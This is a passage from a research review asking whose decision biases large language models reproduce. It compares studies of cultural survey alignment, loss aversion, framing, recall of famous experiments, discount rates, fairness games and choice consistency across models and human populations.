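Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, ran a broader check on twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They used ten survey questions that place countries on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Two models refused some of the questions, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place them. The other ten all fell in the self-expressive half, where Western countries lie. Their average position was only 0.39 map units from the one an earlier study had found for OpenAI's models.

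That earlier study put the models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also finds Western answers from a model acting as a "typical person", but places them in the Catholic European part of the map.

Nguyen and Ahmad think that such positions are too unstable for fine distinctions. For each model and question, they compared noise with signal:

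NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt runs repeatedly, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 wordings of the instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. For GPT-4o on a question about national priorities, these were 0.42, 1.14 and 0.67, so the noise (σ_seed + σ_prompt) was about 2.3 times the signal (σ_culture). This ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that could be scored. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

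However, the denominator of this ratio, σ_culture, measures differences between models. If every model gave the same Western answer, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large. A high ratio therefore undermines claims that one model is more Western than another, but it isn't evidence against a Western lean that they share. Changing the tone didn't remove that lean either, since both the friendly and the combative instructions pushed the models further towards self-expression on average.

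Nguyen and Ahmad also suggest that the Western lean has less to do with the training text than with the instrument, a short survey in English. Three versions of Qwen2.5, which was trained on a great deal of Chinese text, all landed in the self-expressive half. AceGPT, which was further trained on Arabic text, refused to answer the question about national pride. When Nguyen and Ahmad substituted the midpoint of the scale for illustration, AceGPT landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby.

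Their doubt is reasonable, but these two cases are weak evidence against the training text as an explanation. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that all the prompts were in English, and a model that learned from both Chinese and English may answer an English question mainly from its English text. AceGPT's Arabic training came after its pretraining, so it may have changed less than a model that started with Arabic would. A refusal to answer does not show what values a model has. A better test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models on text from different populations and question both in each language, but this would be very expensive.

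### From opinions to choices

Inferring decision biases from any of these results requires assuming that whatever slants a model's opinions slants its choices in the same direction. The usual argument is that the model learns both from the same texts by the same writers. Someone who writes online about religion or divorce also writes about buying a car, taking out insurance or quarrelling over a refund. If most of those writers are Western, the model should learn Western habits of choice along with Western opinions.

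Some evidence suggests that pretraining shapes choice anomalies. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, repeating each combination three times. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, including framing, loss aversion and status-quo bias, by comparing each model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one with a feature that misleads people. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of scores across the 32 biases than models with the same instruction data. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B gave the same result.

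This supports one half of the argument, that the biases go back to pretraining. It doesn't show whose biases they are, since a bias could enter the pretraining text from Western writers, from writers everywhere or from psychology textbooks. T5 and OLMo also differ in a way that counts against a simple link between writers and biases. Both models learned largely from English web text, but after their original instruction training, T5 favoured sure outcomes more than a consistent chooser would, as people often do, while OLMo showed the opposite tendency. Differences in their instruction data may explain part of the gap.

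There are other reasons to doubt that a slant in a model's opinions extends to its choices. People state their opinions on religion outright but seldom write down which coin-toss bets they would refuse, so a model has to infer its choices from much less direct evidence. Developers also work on how a model talks about contested subjects. Nguyen and Ahmad report that Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings, which they attribute to safety training. Few developers would have a reason to adjust how a model prices a coffee mug, so a slant that post-training introduced into the opinions might be missing from the choices.

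The assumption also requires that the bias differ between populations. If people everywhere were equally attached to the status quo, a model that learned only from Westerners would show the same bias as one that learned from everybody.

### Young, wealthy investors

The evidence closest to choice comes from *ChatGPT and Perception Biases in Investments*, by Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues (2024). They asked 1,272 people, whose median age and income were close to the US medians, to rate stocks, bonds and cash on a scale from 1 to 5. They sorted them into eight groups by gender, age and income, splitting age and income at the median. Then they asked GPT-4 the same questions 150 times, without describing a respondent, and checked which group's ratings each set of answers most resembled.

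Of the 150 default answers, 82 (55 per cent) were closest to those of young men with high incomes, and 42 were closest to those of young women with high incomes. An even spread would have put about 19 in each group. Fedyk and colleagues also asked the model to state the age, gender and income of the person it was imagining. All 150 people it described earned more than the median, and only nine were 39 or older, but 56 per cent were women. The model therefore often described a woman but gave ratings more like a man's.

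The finding about men may be less reliable than the one about age and income. The abstract of a later version of the paper, *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, mentions only "young high-income individuals". Assigning each answer to the nearest group can also make a small difference look large. Men gave stocks an average rating of 3.9 and women 3.6, so a slight shift in the model's ratings could move many answers from one group to the other.

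All eight groups in this study come from a sample matched to the American population, so the slant towards young people with high incomes lies within one Western country, which a comparison of nations could not show. A simulated chooser could match the United States better than any other nation and still misrepresent most Americans. The study does not test whether GPT-4 invests more like an American than like an Indonesian. A comparison with investors in 53 nations, described later, is more informative on that question.

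Fedyk and colleagues asked people to rate stocks and bonds, and also to choose between each pair of investments, which allowed them to look for inconsistency. A liking for stocks is a preference, not an anomaly, but someone who prefers stocks to bonds, bonds to cash and cash to stocks has no stable ranking, which the standard model of rational choice rules out. About 16 per cent of the people gave inconsistent answers of some kind, compared with about 1 per cent of the simulated investors, to whom the researchers had assigned an age, gender and income.

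Those simulated investors had reproduced the differences in ratings between the eight human groups fairly well, with a correlation of .73. So the model could resemble Americans in what they liked without showing their inconsistency. This difference in consistency is partly due to how people used the answer "indifferent", because nearly everyone who expressed a definite preference in all three pairs was consistent. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a population's preferences will also have its anomalies.

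### What "educated" means in these studies

Most of the evidence so far concerns the "Western" in WEIRD. To look at each part of the label separately, Zhou and colleagues ranked countries by how closely a model's survey answers matched those of their people. They then ranked the countries by, for example, average years of schooling, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, the Kendall correlation, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones:

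| Ranking of countries by | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western or not | .28 | .25 | .23 | .11 | .14 |
| Years of schooling | .24 | .25 | .26 | .16 | .20 |
| Industrial performance | .15 | .17 | .17 | .13 | .11 |
| Income per person | .17 | .16 | .18 | .15 | .17 |
| Political rights | .42 | .40 | .38 | .30 | .30 |

The correlation of .25 between a country's schooling and how closely it matches the model is weak. If we pick two countries at random, the one with more schooling will match the model more closely about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Political rights predict the match better than schooling does for all five models.

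The correlations for income are surprisingly low beside those in *Which Humans?*. Atari and colleagues found an ordinary correlation of .85 for income per person, which would usually correspond to a Kendall correlation of about .65, but here GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are at .17 and .16. This may be because the two papers define resemblance differently. Atari and colleagues compared average answers, while Zhou and colleagues compared how answers were distributed over the options. A model that nearly always picks the same option will look closest, on the second definition, to countries where most people agree with each other. How WEIRD a model appears therefore depends a good deal on how resemblance is defined.

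A country's average schooling is also only indirect evidence of whether a model resembles educated people, because a model could match countries with good schools yet answer like people in those countries who left school early. Researchers have to compare people within a country to find out. Nguyen and Ahmad cite a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models disproportionately reflect the opinions of educated, wealthy and left-leaning people. But that study measured opinions rather than decision biases, and Fedyk and colleagues grouped their investors by income, age and gender, not schooling. High earners tend to have more education, so the investment results hint at an educated slant but don't measure it.

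Strong loss aversion in a model would not be a sign that it reproduces educated people either, because in the two human studies with the euro tosses, participants' loss aversion either fell with education or was unrelated to it.

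## The view that models reproduce the published literature on bias

A third view is that language models show biases because their training text includes papers, textbooks and popular articles describing those biases. For example, a model could refuse a bet on a coin toss because it learned from these sources that people refuse such bets, without having learned the refusal from anyone's everyday choices. If so, the humans whose choices models reproduce are the participants in famous experiments.

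A published experiment on bias includes both the participants' answers and the researcher's explanation of why those answers were mistaken. A model will look biased on a famous problem if it repeats the answers and rational if it repeats the explanation. The view therefore firmly predicts only that models will treat a famous task differently from an equivalent unpublished one.

### Invented currencies and invented experiments

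The most direct evidence for this view comes from Yechiam and Tarabeih, who tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They first told the models about two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, which have the same value. People nevertheless preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was 10, about 38 per cent of the simulated choosers took it in the currency that people preferred but not in the other. When the sure amount was 5, so that taking it halved the average winnings, 17 per cent still did so. (In half of the sessions the Tana was the favourite.)

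In the second experiment, people reportedly preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the two currencies equally would make the same choice, so it was not evidence that people liked either currency more. The models copied these choices about as strongly as before, and in every session GPT-4o's written answer treated them as a sign that people liked Tenits.

To study loss aversion, Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models a description of an invented experiment with the six coin tosses that win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In one version, most participants refused every toss that could lose $4 or more. In the other, most refused only the toss that could lose $7. The invented sample had either 43 people or 10,583. After reading the description, the models made the same six decisions themselves.

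In the last experiment the reports were real. The models read the abstract of one of three meta-analyses of loss aversion and then decided on nine tosses, with losses of up to $10. GPT-4o also did this with the full papers, which were too long for Qwen. The average loss-aversion coefficients (λ) came out as follows:

| What the model read first | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented experiment, loss-averse people (10,583 / 43) | 1.26 / 1.22 | 1.74 / 1.74 |
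| Invented experiment, gain-seeking people (10,583 / 43) | 1.07 / 1.07 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Full paper reporting a λ of 1.96 | 1.52 | – |
| Full paper reporting a λ of 1.07 | 1.08 | – |
| No paper | 1.09 | slightly gain seeking |

The size of the invented sample made almost no difference, although 43 people are much weaker evidence about people in general than 10,583. Qwen seems to have given the majority's answers. Under Yechiam and Tarabeih's scoring rule, someone who accepted the tosses losing $2 and $3 and refused the rest, as the loss-averse sample on balance did, would have a λ of 1.75, and someone who followed the gain-seeking majority would have one of 0.93. Qwen's averages are almost identical to these. So Qwen reproduced the majority's answers but not the disagreement among the participants.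 In the loss-averse version, 40 per cent of them had accepted the toss that loses $5.

The paper reporting the highest loss aversion coefficient (λ) describes loss aversion as a bias, and GPT-4o became more loss averse after reading it. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. Bini and colleagues got a similar result using their summary of the classic 1979 paper. But the effect depends on how the researcher asks. When GPT-4o decided on all six tosses in a single answer, the reported behaviour changed its decisions only on the toss where the win and the loss were equal.

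### From the prompt to the training text

The experiments show that a report can change a model's answers when it is in the prompt, as all of these were. They don't test whether a model given only the coin toss would be loss averse because the same report was among the trillions of words in its training text.

The instructions further weaken the evidence from the meta-analyses. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models an abstract about how much people dislike losses and told them to answer "using *only* the information provided below". A person with a λ of 1.96 would accept a loss of up to 6/1.96, or about $3.06. On the list of tosses, that person would accept $3 and refuse $4, which the scoring rule converts to a λ of 1.75. GPT-4o scored 1.79. It may have worked out which answers the abstract implied and given them, as instructed. The invented experiments came without this instruction, so they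 are better evidence of copying.

GPT-4o's answers when it was shown no paper fit this view poorly. They gave a λ of 1.09, while the average across 150 published studies is 1.96. If training on that literature had made GPT-4o copy the participants, it should have been much more loss averse before it saw an abstract. It may also have learned from the same papers that refusing a favourable toss is a mistake, but a theory that allows for both strong loss aversion and almost none does not explain much.

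To test whether training on reports creates a bias, researchers would have to control the training. They could train copies of one model on separate sets of papers that differ only in the λ they report, and then offer each copy the coin tosses with no paper in the prompt. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, ran an experiment of this kind on trust. They wrote four matched sets of about 12,000 documents describing why people use AI systems, and trained copies of Qwen3-32B on them. In one set, users mostly want to help others, and in another they mostly want to exploit others.

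The models then played a trust game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner may return some of it. When the record showed that the partner had returned little in ten earlier exchanges, the copies trained on descriptions of helpful users still sent about $4.30, while those trained on descriptions of exploitative users sent $0.08. A second model, OLMo, sent a stranger $3.40 after the helpful-user training and $1.10 after the exploitative-user training. So descriptions of people in the training text can change a model's choices without appearing in the prompt. But when there was no record of the partner's behaviour, both kinds of training made Qwen send more than the original model did. *Social Priors* also used documents about motives, not experimental results, and added them in a concentrated batch at the end of training. *Alignment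 Pretraining* (2026) is closer to how models are exposed to the literature, because it added documents about how AI systems behave during pretraining itself.

Such an experiment would show that papers can create a bias, but not that they created the biases of existing models. One way to investigate whether they did is to test a model that cannot have learned from them. The language model talkie-1930-13b learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930, half a century before the first papers on loss aversion. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* points out that such "vintage" models could help separate what all language models have in common from what they learn from a particular body of text. If talkie refused favourable coin tosses, the literature on bias could not be the reason. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used it to answer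 twelve moral questions, which does not settle the matter, but it could also answer questions about gambles. Any loss aversion it showed would still come from a narrow group, people who published in English before 1930.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar words

An easier test is to reword a famous task. If a model recalls the published version, its answers should change when the wording changes but the problem stays the same. Researchers have often done this with the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error, called the conjunction fallacy, is about probability and is not a choice anomaly, but its fame makes it useful here. *A Peek into Token Bias*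 (2024) replaced Linda with "Bob" in a worked example, because changing the name should not affect a model that understands the logic. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes an earlier test by Gaurav Suri and colleagues, who wrote a new version about a woman reading in a café. GPT-3.5 still made the error, so it was not just repeating an answer about Linda.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found a much sharper difference between original and edited problems in Jev, a model built to make fast decisions for other software. Jev picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. They gave it tasks based on the original studies of several biases, along with edited versions of most of those tasks. Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500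 times. They then wrote 30 more versions. Jev was always right on eleven, always wrong on nine and mixed on the other ten, and 54 per cent of the 15,000 responses were wrong.

The effect of gain-loss framing was less obvious because it appeared mainly in Jev's probabilities. In the original human experiment, 72 per cent of people took the sure option when the question described gains, and 22 per cent did when it described the same results as losses. Jev took the sure option in every response to the gain version and in 97 per cent of responses to the loss version, so its answers alone showed hardly any bias. But in the original scenario, describing the results as losses raised the probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points on average, the same direction as in people. In the edited scenario, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points.

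A framing effect that reverses when the story changes doesn't look like a stable preference, and recall of the original story would explain the reversal. Imperatrice and colleagues don't claim that Jev memorised anything, and another of their tasks suggests a more general tendency. People tend to continue a bad project because they have already spent money on it, which is called the sunk-cost fallacy. All 2,000 of Jev's responses were against investing, but earlier spending raised its probability of investing by about 5 or 6 points in the original scenario and 9 in the edited one. If recall alone produced the effect, it should have been weaker in the unfamiliar version.

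One original and one edited version of each task are also not enough to tell how much ordinary changes of wording matter. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) measured this in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They wrote four scenarios, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each with 600 people, units or hectares (or $600,000) at risk. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky one saves everything or nothing. They worded each scenario once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, then paraphrased one of these versions twice. In some runs, the models could read two, three or four cards with more details about the options before choosing.

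Without cards, all six models chose the safe option less often when the question described losses than when it described gains. The gap ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, with GPT-4o at 41 and GPT-4.1 at 62. In the classic experiment it was 50. The paraphrases kept the same numbers and gain or loss wording, yet the gap without cards differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Jev's swing from 34 to −11 is 45 points. The two studies measure different things, probabilities in one and choices in the other, but a change of that size could well come from sensitivity to wording, without any memory of the original.

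The best hint of recall in Chandramouli and Gernand's results comes from the runs with cards. In these runs, the framing gap for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 almost disappeared in every scenario except the outbreak. When the safe option was worded as 400 people dying for certain, GPT-4.1 chose it in 73 per cent of runs and GPT-4o in 66 per cent, against at least 97 per cent in all the other scenarios. The outbreak resembles the "Asian disease" problem, the most famous framing experiment, so the models may have been recalling it. But the outbreak is also the only scenario that involves deaths, and a model might gamble to avoid deaths without having been trained on the original problem. Chandramouli and Gernand mention both explanations but tested neither. The cards also mostly gave reasons against gambling, which would shrink the gap even if the model remained as sensitive to framing as before.

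They also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students at Pennsylvania State University. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points less often in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios. The students saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, in that order, so the topics or fatigue may explain part of the difference. The results don't show that the models are more susceptible to framing than students are.

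A small rewording can also change the meaning of a question. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder and colleagues argue that models cannot simulate people in situations too far from their training text. In their test, as Cummins describes it, people changed their moral judgements when a small edit changed the meaning of a scenario, but models gave nearly the same ratings as before. This fits the idea that models answer the familiar problem a question resembles rather than the question itself. Only one of 53 studies of simulated participants had compared models with people on new scenarios, according to a review cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026).

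### Results that recall does not explain

A model that repeats the published literature should also repeat findings that later experiments failed to confirm. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) tested this with 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments with new participants. The simulated participants showed some of the effects that the project had confirmed, but few of those it had not. Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, however, so the models could have learned from those as well as from the original papers.

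Null results also help test this view. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 reproduced between 73 and 81 per cent of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments. It often produced larger effects than people did, and it sometimes produced an effect where the original paper had reported none. Simply recalling the published results would not produce these extra effects, but a general expectation that psychology experiments find effects might.

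Models also seem unable to recall most papers in detail. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 papers. The model claimed to recall 14, but it could not give an effect size within 0.2 standard deviations of the published one for any of them. This makes it less likely that models answer ordinary research questions from memories of particular studies. It is little evidence about classics such as the Asian disease problem, which textbooks have repeated for decades and which is much more prominent than a typical paper.

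If models only recalled the published literature on bias, we would not expect the link that Horton and colleagues found between weak maths and misvaluing boxes of money. We also would not expect the split between preferences and beliefs in Bini and colleagues' tests, because papers describe human errors in both.

### A bias carried by ordinary language

Payne (2025) offers a different explanation in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*. If ordinary language carries attitudes to risk, in sayings such as "desperate times call for desperate measures" and "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush", a model will learn those attitudes along with the language, even if its training data includes no papers on framing.

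Payne wrote new scenarios so that models could not have met them before, and gave them to five systems, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3. Each scenario has three options with the same average result:

1 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

Payne scored the safe option 0, the moderate gamble 1 and the long shot 2, and measured the framing effect as the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version. The effect was between 1.40 and 1.84 out of a possible 2 in a championship game, between 0.24 and 0.64 in a border dispute, and close to zero in a company merger. In a career change it was negative for all five systems, which took fewer risks when the scenario described losses. Payne argues that a model following a remembered rule, such as "gamble more when losing", would have followed it in every scenario.

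The argument works against a crude version of the recall view, but Payne's scenarios don't isolate framing, because their gain and loss versions describe different situations. In the championship scenario, the score is level with two minutes left in the gain version, but the team is 15 points behind in the loss version. A coach who is 15 points down has good reason to try something drastic, and GPT-4o gave this reason when it chose the long shot. Similarly, the loss version of the career scenario describes an industry with widespread layoffs, where a guaranteed job is a sensible choice. In the disease problem, by contrast, both versions describe the same result, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die.

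This may also be why Payne found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were as susceptible as the others. But Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found that gain-loss framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

Payne also removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same decisions in mathematical notation, and the framing effect vanished. Both models almost always said the options were equally good, and when they had to choose one, they took the safe option every time. Payne concludes that the bias is in the language, but the recall view predicts the same result, because removing the story also removes any cue to recall a published experiment. In addition, o3's working set the value of a result equal to its size, V(Δ) = Δ, which makes indifference the only correct answer.

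Testing a model on new scenarios rules out memory of a particular question, but the model could still be applying a general lesson from the literature. Payne cites a 2005 review of how political scientists have used prospect theory, the theory that introduced loss aversion. A model could have learned from political science that leaders take more risks when they are losing territory, and applied this to a border dispute it had never seen. Ordinary language and the literature are also hard to separate because writers outside universities now use the literature's ideas, as when a newspaper column warns investors about loss aversion.

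### Whose choices the literature records

If recall explains a model's biases, they come from the participants in the best-known experiments, who were mostly students, an even narrower group than Western, educated people. Few texts that mention an experiment identify its participants. A textbook is more likely to say that "people" prefer the sure option, and nothing in that wording would lead a model trained on it to limit the result to students.

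Repetition would also count for more than the number of participants. Suppose that one experiment on 100 students finds a λ of 2 and appears in 900 texts, while another, on 10,000 people in several countries, finds a λ of 1.2 and appears in 100. Weighted by texts, the average is

(900 × 2 + 100 × 1.2)/1,000 = 1.92

and weighted by participants it is 1.21. A model that learned from how often each result appears would end up close to the students. Yechiam and Tarabeih's models paid no attention to the difference between 43 participants and 10,583 even when the prompt stated it, so there is little reason to expect training to correct for sample size.

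The remedy would also differ. Developers could reduce a Western slant in ordinary writing by training on more text by people from other societies. If the bias comes from the research literature, more text in Chinese or Arabic might change very little, since a Chinese textbook on behavioural economics describes many of the same experiments on the same American and Israeli students.

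## The view that models choose like no human population

A fourth answer is that a model's biases match those of no human population, whereas the first three trace them to people in general, Western writers or the participants in famous experiments. Models learn about choice from human text, but they do so by predicting words and then training on ratings, which is not how any person learns to choose, so their choices might fall outside the range of human populations. On this view, a model could still match people on a particular task, but it should differ from them in how consistent its choices are, how strong each tendency is, how it arrives at its answers and how much those answers vary.

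### More consistent than people, in the right format

Economists can test whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing what the person likes. Suppose a shopper has 100 points a day to spend on meat and tomatoes. On Monday meat costs 1 point per unit and tomatoes cost 2, and she buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. On Tuesday the prices swap, and she buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. On each day, she could have bought the other day's basket for only 80 points. If she always likes having more, no stable ranking of the baskets explains both choices.

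A common score measures how serious such contradictions are. It treats the chosen basket as preferred only to baskets that would have cost at most a fraction e of the budget. The score is the largest e that leaves no contradiction. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1, and the shopper scores 0.8.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, sets of 25 decisions with varying prices. In one version the goods were meat and tomatoes. In the others they were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, or money for oneself and for a stranger. They ran each version 100 times and also tested 347 people from a representative US sample. The average scores were:

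| Chooser and format | Risk | Waiting | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard format | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT, standard format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT, prices expressed the other way round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT, choice from 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

In the standard format, "1 point = X units", GPT was slightly more consistent than the Americans, and also more consistent than the people in earlier studies, whose average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. When Chen and colleagues changed the wording to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget unchanged, GPT's scores fell sharply, and in the sharing task it tended to buy more of whichever good had become more expensive. People's scores fell too, but by less. GPT therefore differed from people in two ways, because it was more consistent in the standard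 format and more sensitive to the change of format.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models against four axioms of rational choice and found that models satisfied them more often with reasoning switched on. A chooser who satisfies the axioms can compare any two options, never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, has no sudden jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly, and doesn't reverse a preference when the same third possibility is mixed into both options. Tak and colleagues consider models without reasoning too incoherent for anyone to estimate their preferences. If they are right, many published estimates for older models describe preferences those models didn't have.

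Tak and colleagues then estimated the preferences of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. It switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more on average. It weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities and showed little loss aversion.

The choices described so far fit *Homo economicus*, but the model's other choices do not. It gave lower selling prices than buying prices for the same objects, and other reasoning models did much the same. A consistent trader would name roughly the same price either way. People depart from this standard in the opposite direction, as when the owners of the Canadian mugs asked for more than twice what the choosers thought a mug was worth. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness makes the models quote fair prices instead of holding out for more. Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred known odds to unknown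 ones, as people do, but it asked for a smaller premium for a longer wait, which makes no sense for a person or for *Homo economicus*. The larger Qwen3-8B did not make this mistake, so it may be a fault of one small model.

### Discount rates that point both ways

If models chose like some human population, their discount rates should fall within the human range. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Gemini and Claude both had a discount rate of k = 0.0016 per day. The human benchmark was 0.013, from the control group in an earlier study of heroin patients. Under the formula V = A/(1 + kD), $100 in 100 days is worth about $86 today at the models' rate and $43 at the human rate.

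Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, had found the opposite. They offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay and a smaller amount at once, and looked for the amount at which each model switched. Only three answered sensibly enough to analyse, and four of the others would take $0 now over some positive amount later. The three that could be analysed all discounted the future more steeply than the participants in a human experiment published in 1991.

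The two papers used different tasks. The questionnaire offers small sums after days or months, while the delays in *LLM economicus?* ran from one month to 50 years. A model could be more patient than people over short delays and less patient over long ones if its discounting followed a different curve. For example, a chooser who applies an interest rate of 5 per cent a year values $1,000 in three months at $988, while one who follows the hyperbolic formula with k = 0.01 per month values it at $971. For $1,000 in 50 years the values are $87 and $143, so the first chooser is less patient over the longer delay.

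Some evidence suggests that models apply interest rates. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) asked seven models how much money in the future would be as attractive as $100 now. The median answer was $105 for one year and $259 for ten years, which is what $100 grows to in ten years at 10 per cent a year. But nobody has tested whether this explains the conflict, and the conflicting studies used different models as well as different tasks. *LLM economicus?* tested three models from the GPT-4 generation, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested later ones.

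The method of measurement can also change whether a model looks more or less patient than people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3 by changing the later amount in each of the 27 questions until the model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B looked more patient than people on the ordinary questionnaire, where its k of 0.0025 was well below the human benchmark. It looked less patient when k was calculated from its switching points, which gave a median of 0.018, above the benchmark.

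The switching points were also erratic. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to explain its reasoning first, it chose $31 immediately over $620 in a week. The people whose choices set the benchmark did not do the switching task, so 0.018 can't be fairly compared with 0.013. But the reversal suggests that this model has no stable discount rate to match to any population. Researchers would need to repeat the switching test on Gemini and Claude to learn whether their apparent patience is any more stable.

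### More generous than people

Measures of fairness conflict too, though partly because they measure different things. A common formula gives a player's utility from receiving x when the other player receives y as

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

where α is the dislike of having less than the other player (often called envy) and β the dislike of having more (guilt). Suppose a player divides $10 in a dictator game and gives away g dollars, up to half. The player keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g, so the utility is

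U = (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + g(2β − 1)

If β is below 0.5, giving away a dollar always lowers the player's utility, so the best choice is to keep everything. If β is above 0.5, the best choice is an even split. Economists estimate α from refusals in the ultimatum game.

Ross and colleagues found that models generally showed more guilt and less envy than people, offering more and accepting less. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff working paper, reported a stronger result for recent models that anyone can download, from developers including Mistral, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Most chose a nearly even split in dictator games, and their estimated dislike of inequality was higher than is usual in human experiments. Chen and colleagues had found an early hint of this in GPT-3.5-Turbo. On a scale where 1 is pure selfishness and 0.5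 gives a stranger's money equal weight, the model scored 0.512 and the American participants 0.735.

Cook and colleagues point to post-training as a likely cause, since developers reward answers that seem fair and agreeable. A model trained this way might give away half of an imaginary $10 because generosity makes a good impression. Their other experiments fit this explanation, as the models moved towards keeping more when the same decision was presented as a currency exchange or its social context was otherwise hidden. People are also sensitive to how an experimenter describes a game, so this alone doesn't make the models inhuman. But it means the high estimates apply to prompts that are recognisably about sharing, and a researcher who described the decision differently could get a less generous "population" from the same model.

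### Human-looking totals from a different way of learning

A model can match human averages and still reach its choices differently. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, compared 110 people recruited online with two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Participants, who were not told the odds, chose between two options 100 times and saw after each round what both had paid.

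In one task option A always paid nothing. Option B paid 1 point nine times out of ten and cost 10 points otherwise, an average loss of

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points per round

People chose B 71 per cent of the time and the models 74 to 90 per cent, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented earlier rounds. In a second task, B usually lost 1 point but occasionally earned 10, so it was slightly better than A on average. People chose B only 28 per cent of the time in this task, and the models 14 to 49 per cent. In both tasks people and models behaved as though the rare result hardly counted, and a researcher who looked only at these totals would conclude that they shared a bias.

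The order of the choices suggests another explanation for the apparent bias. Horowitz and Plonsky compared the choices with a simple rule of picking whichever option had the better result in the last round. That rule would choose B in about 90 per cent of rounds in the first task and 10 per cent in the second, which is enough to produce the apparent bias. Averaged over four tasks, the rule matched 78 to 91 per cent of the models' choices and 67 per cent of people's. After B lost 10 points, the models mostly avoided it for one round and then returned to it, even when every prompt listed all the earlier results.

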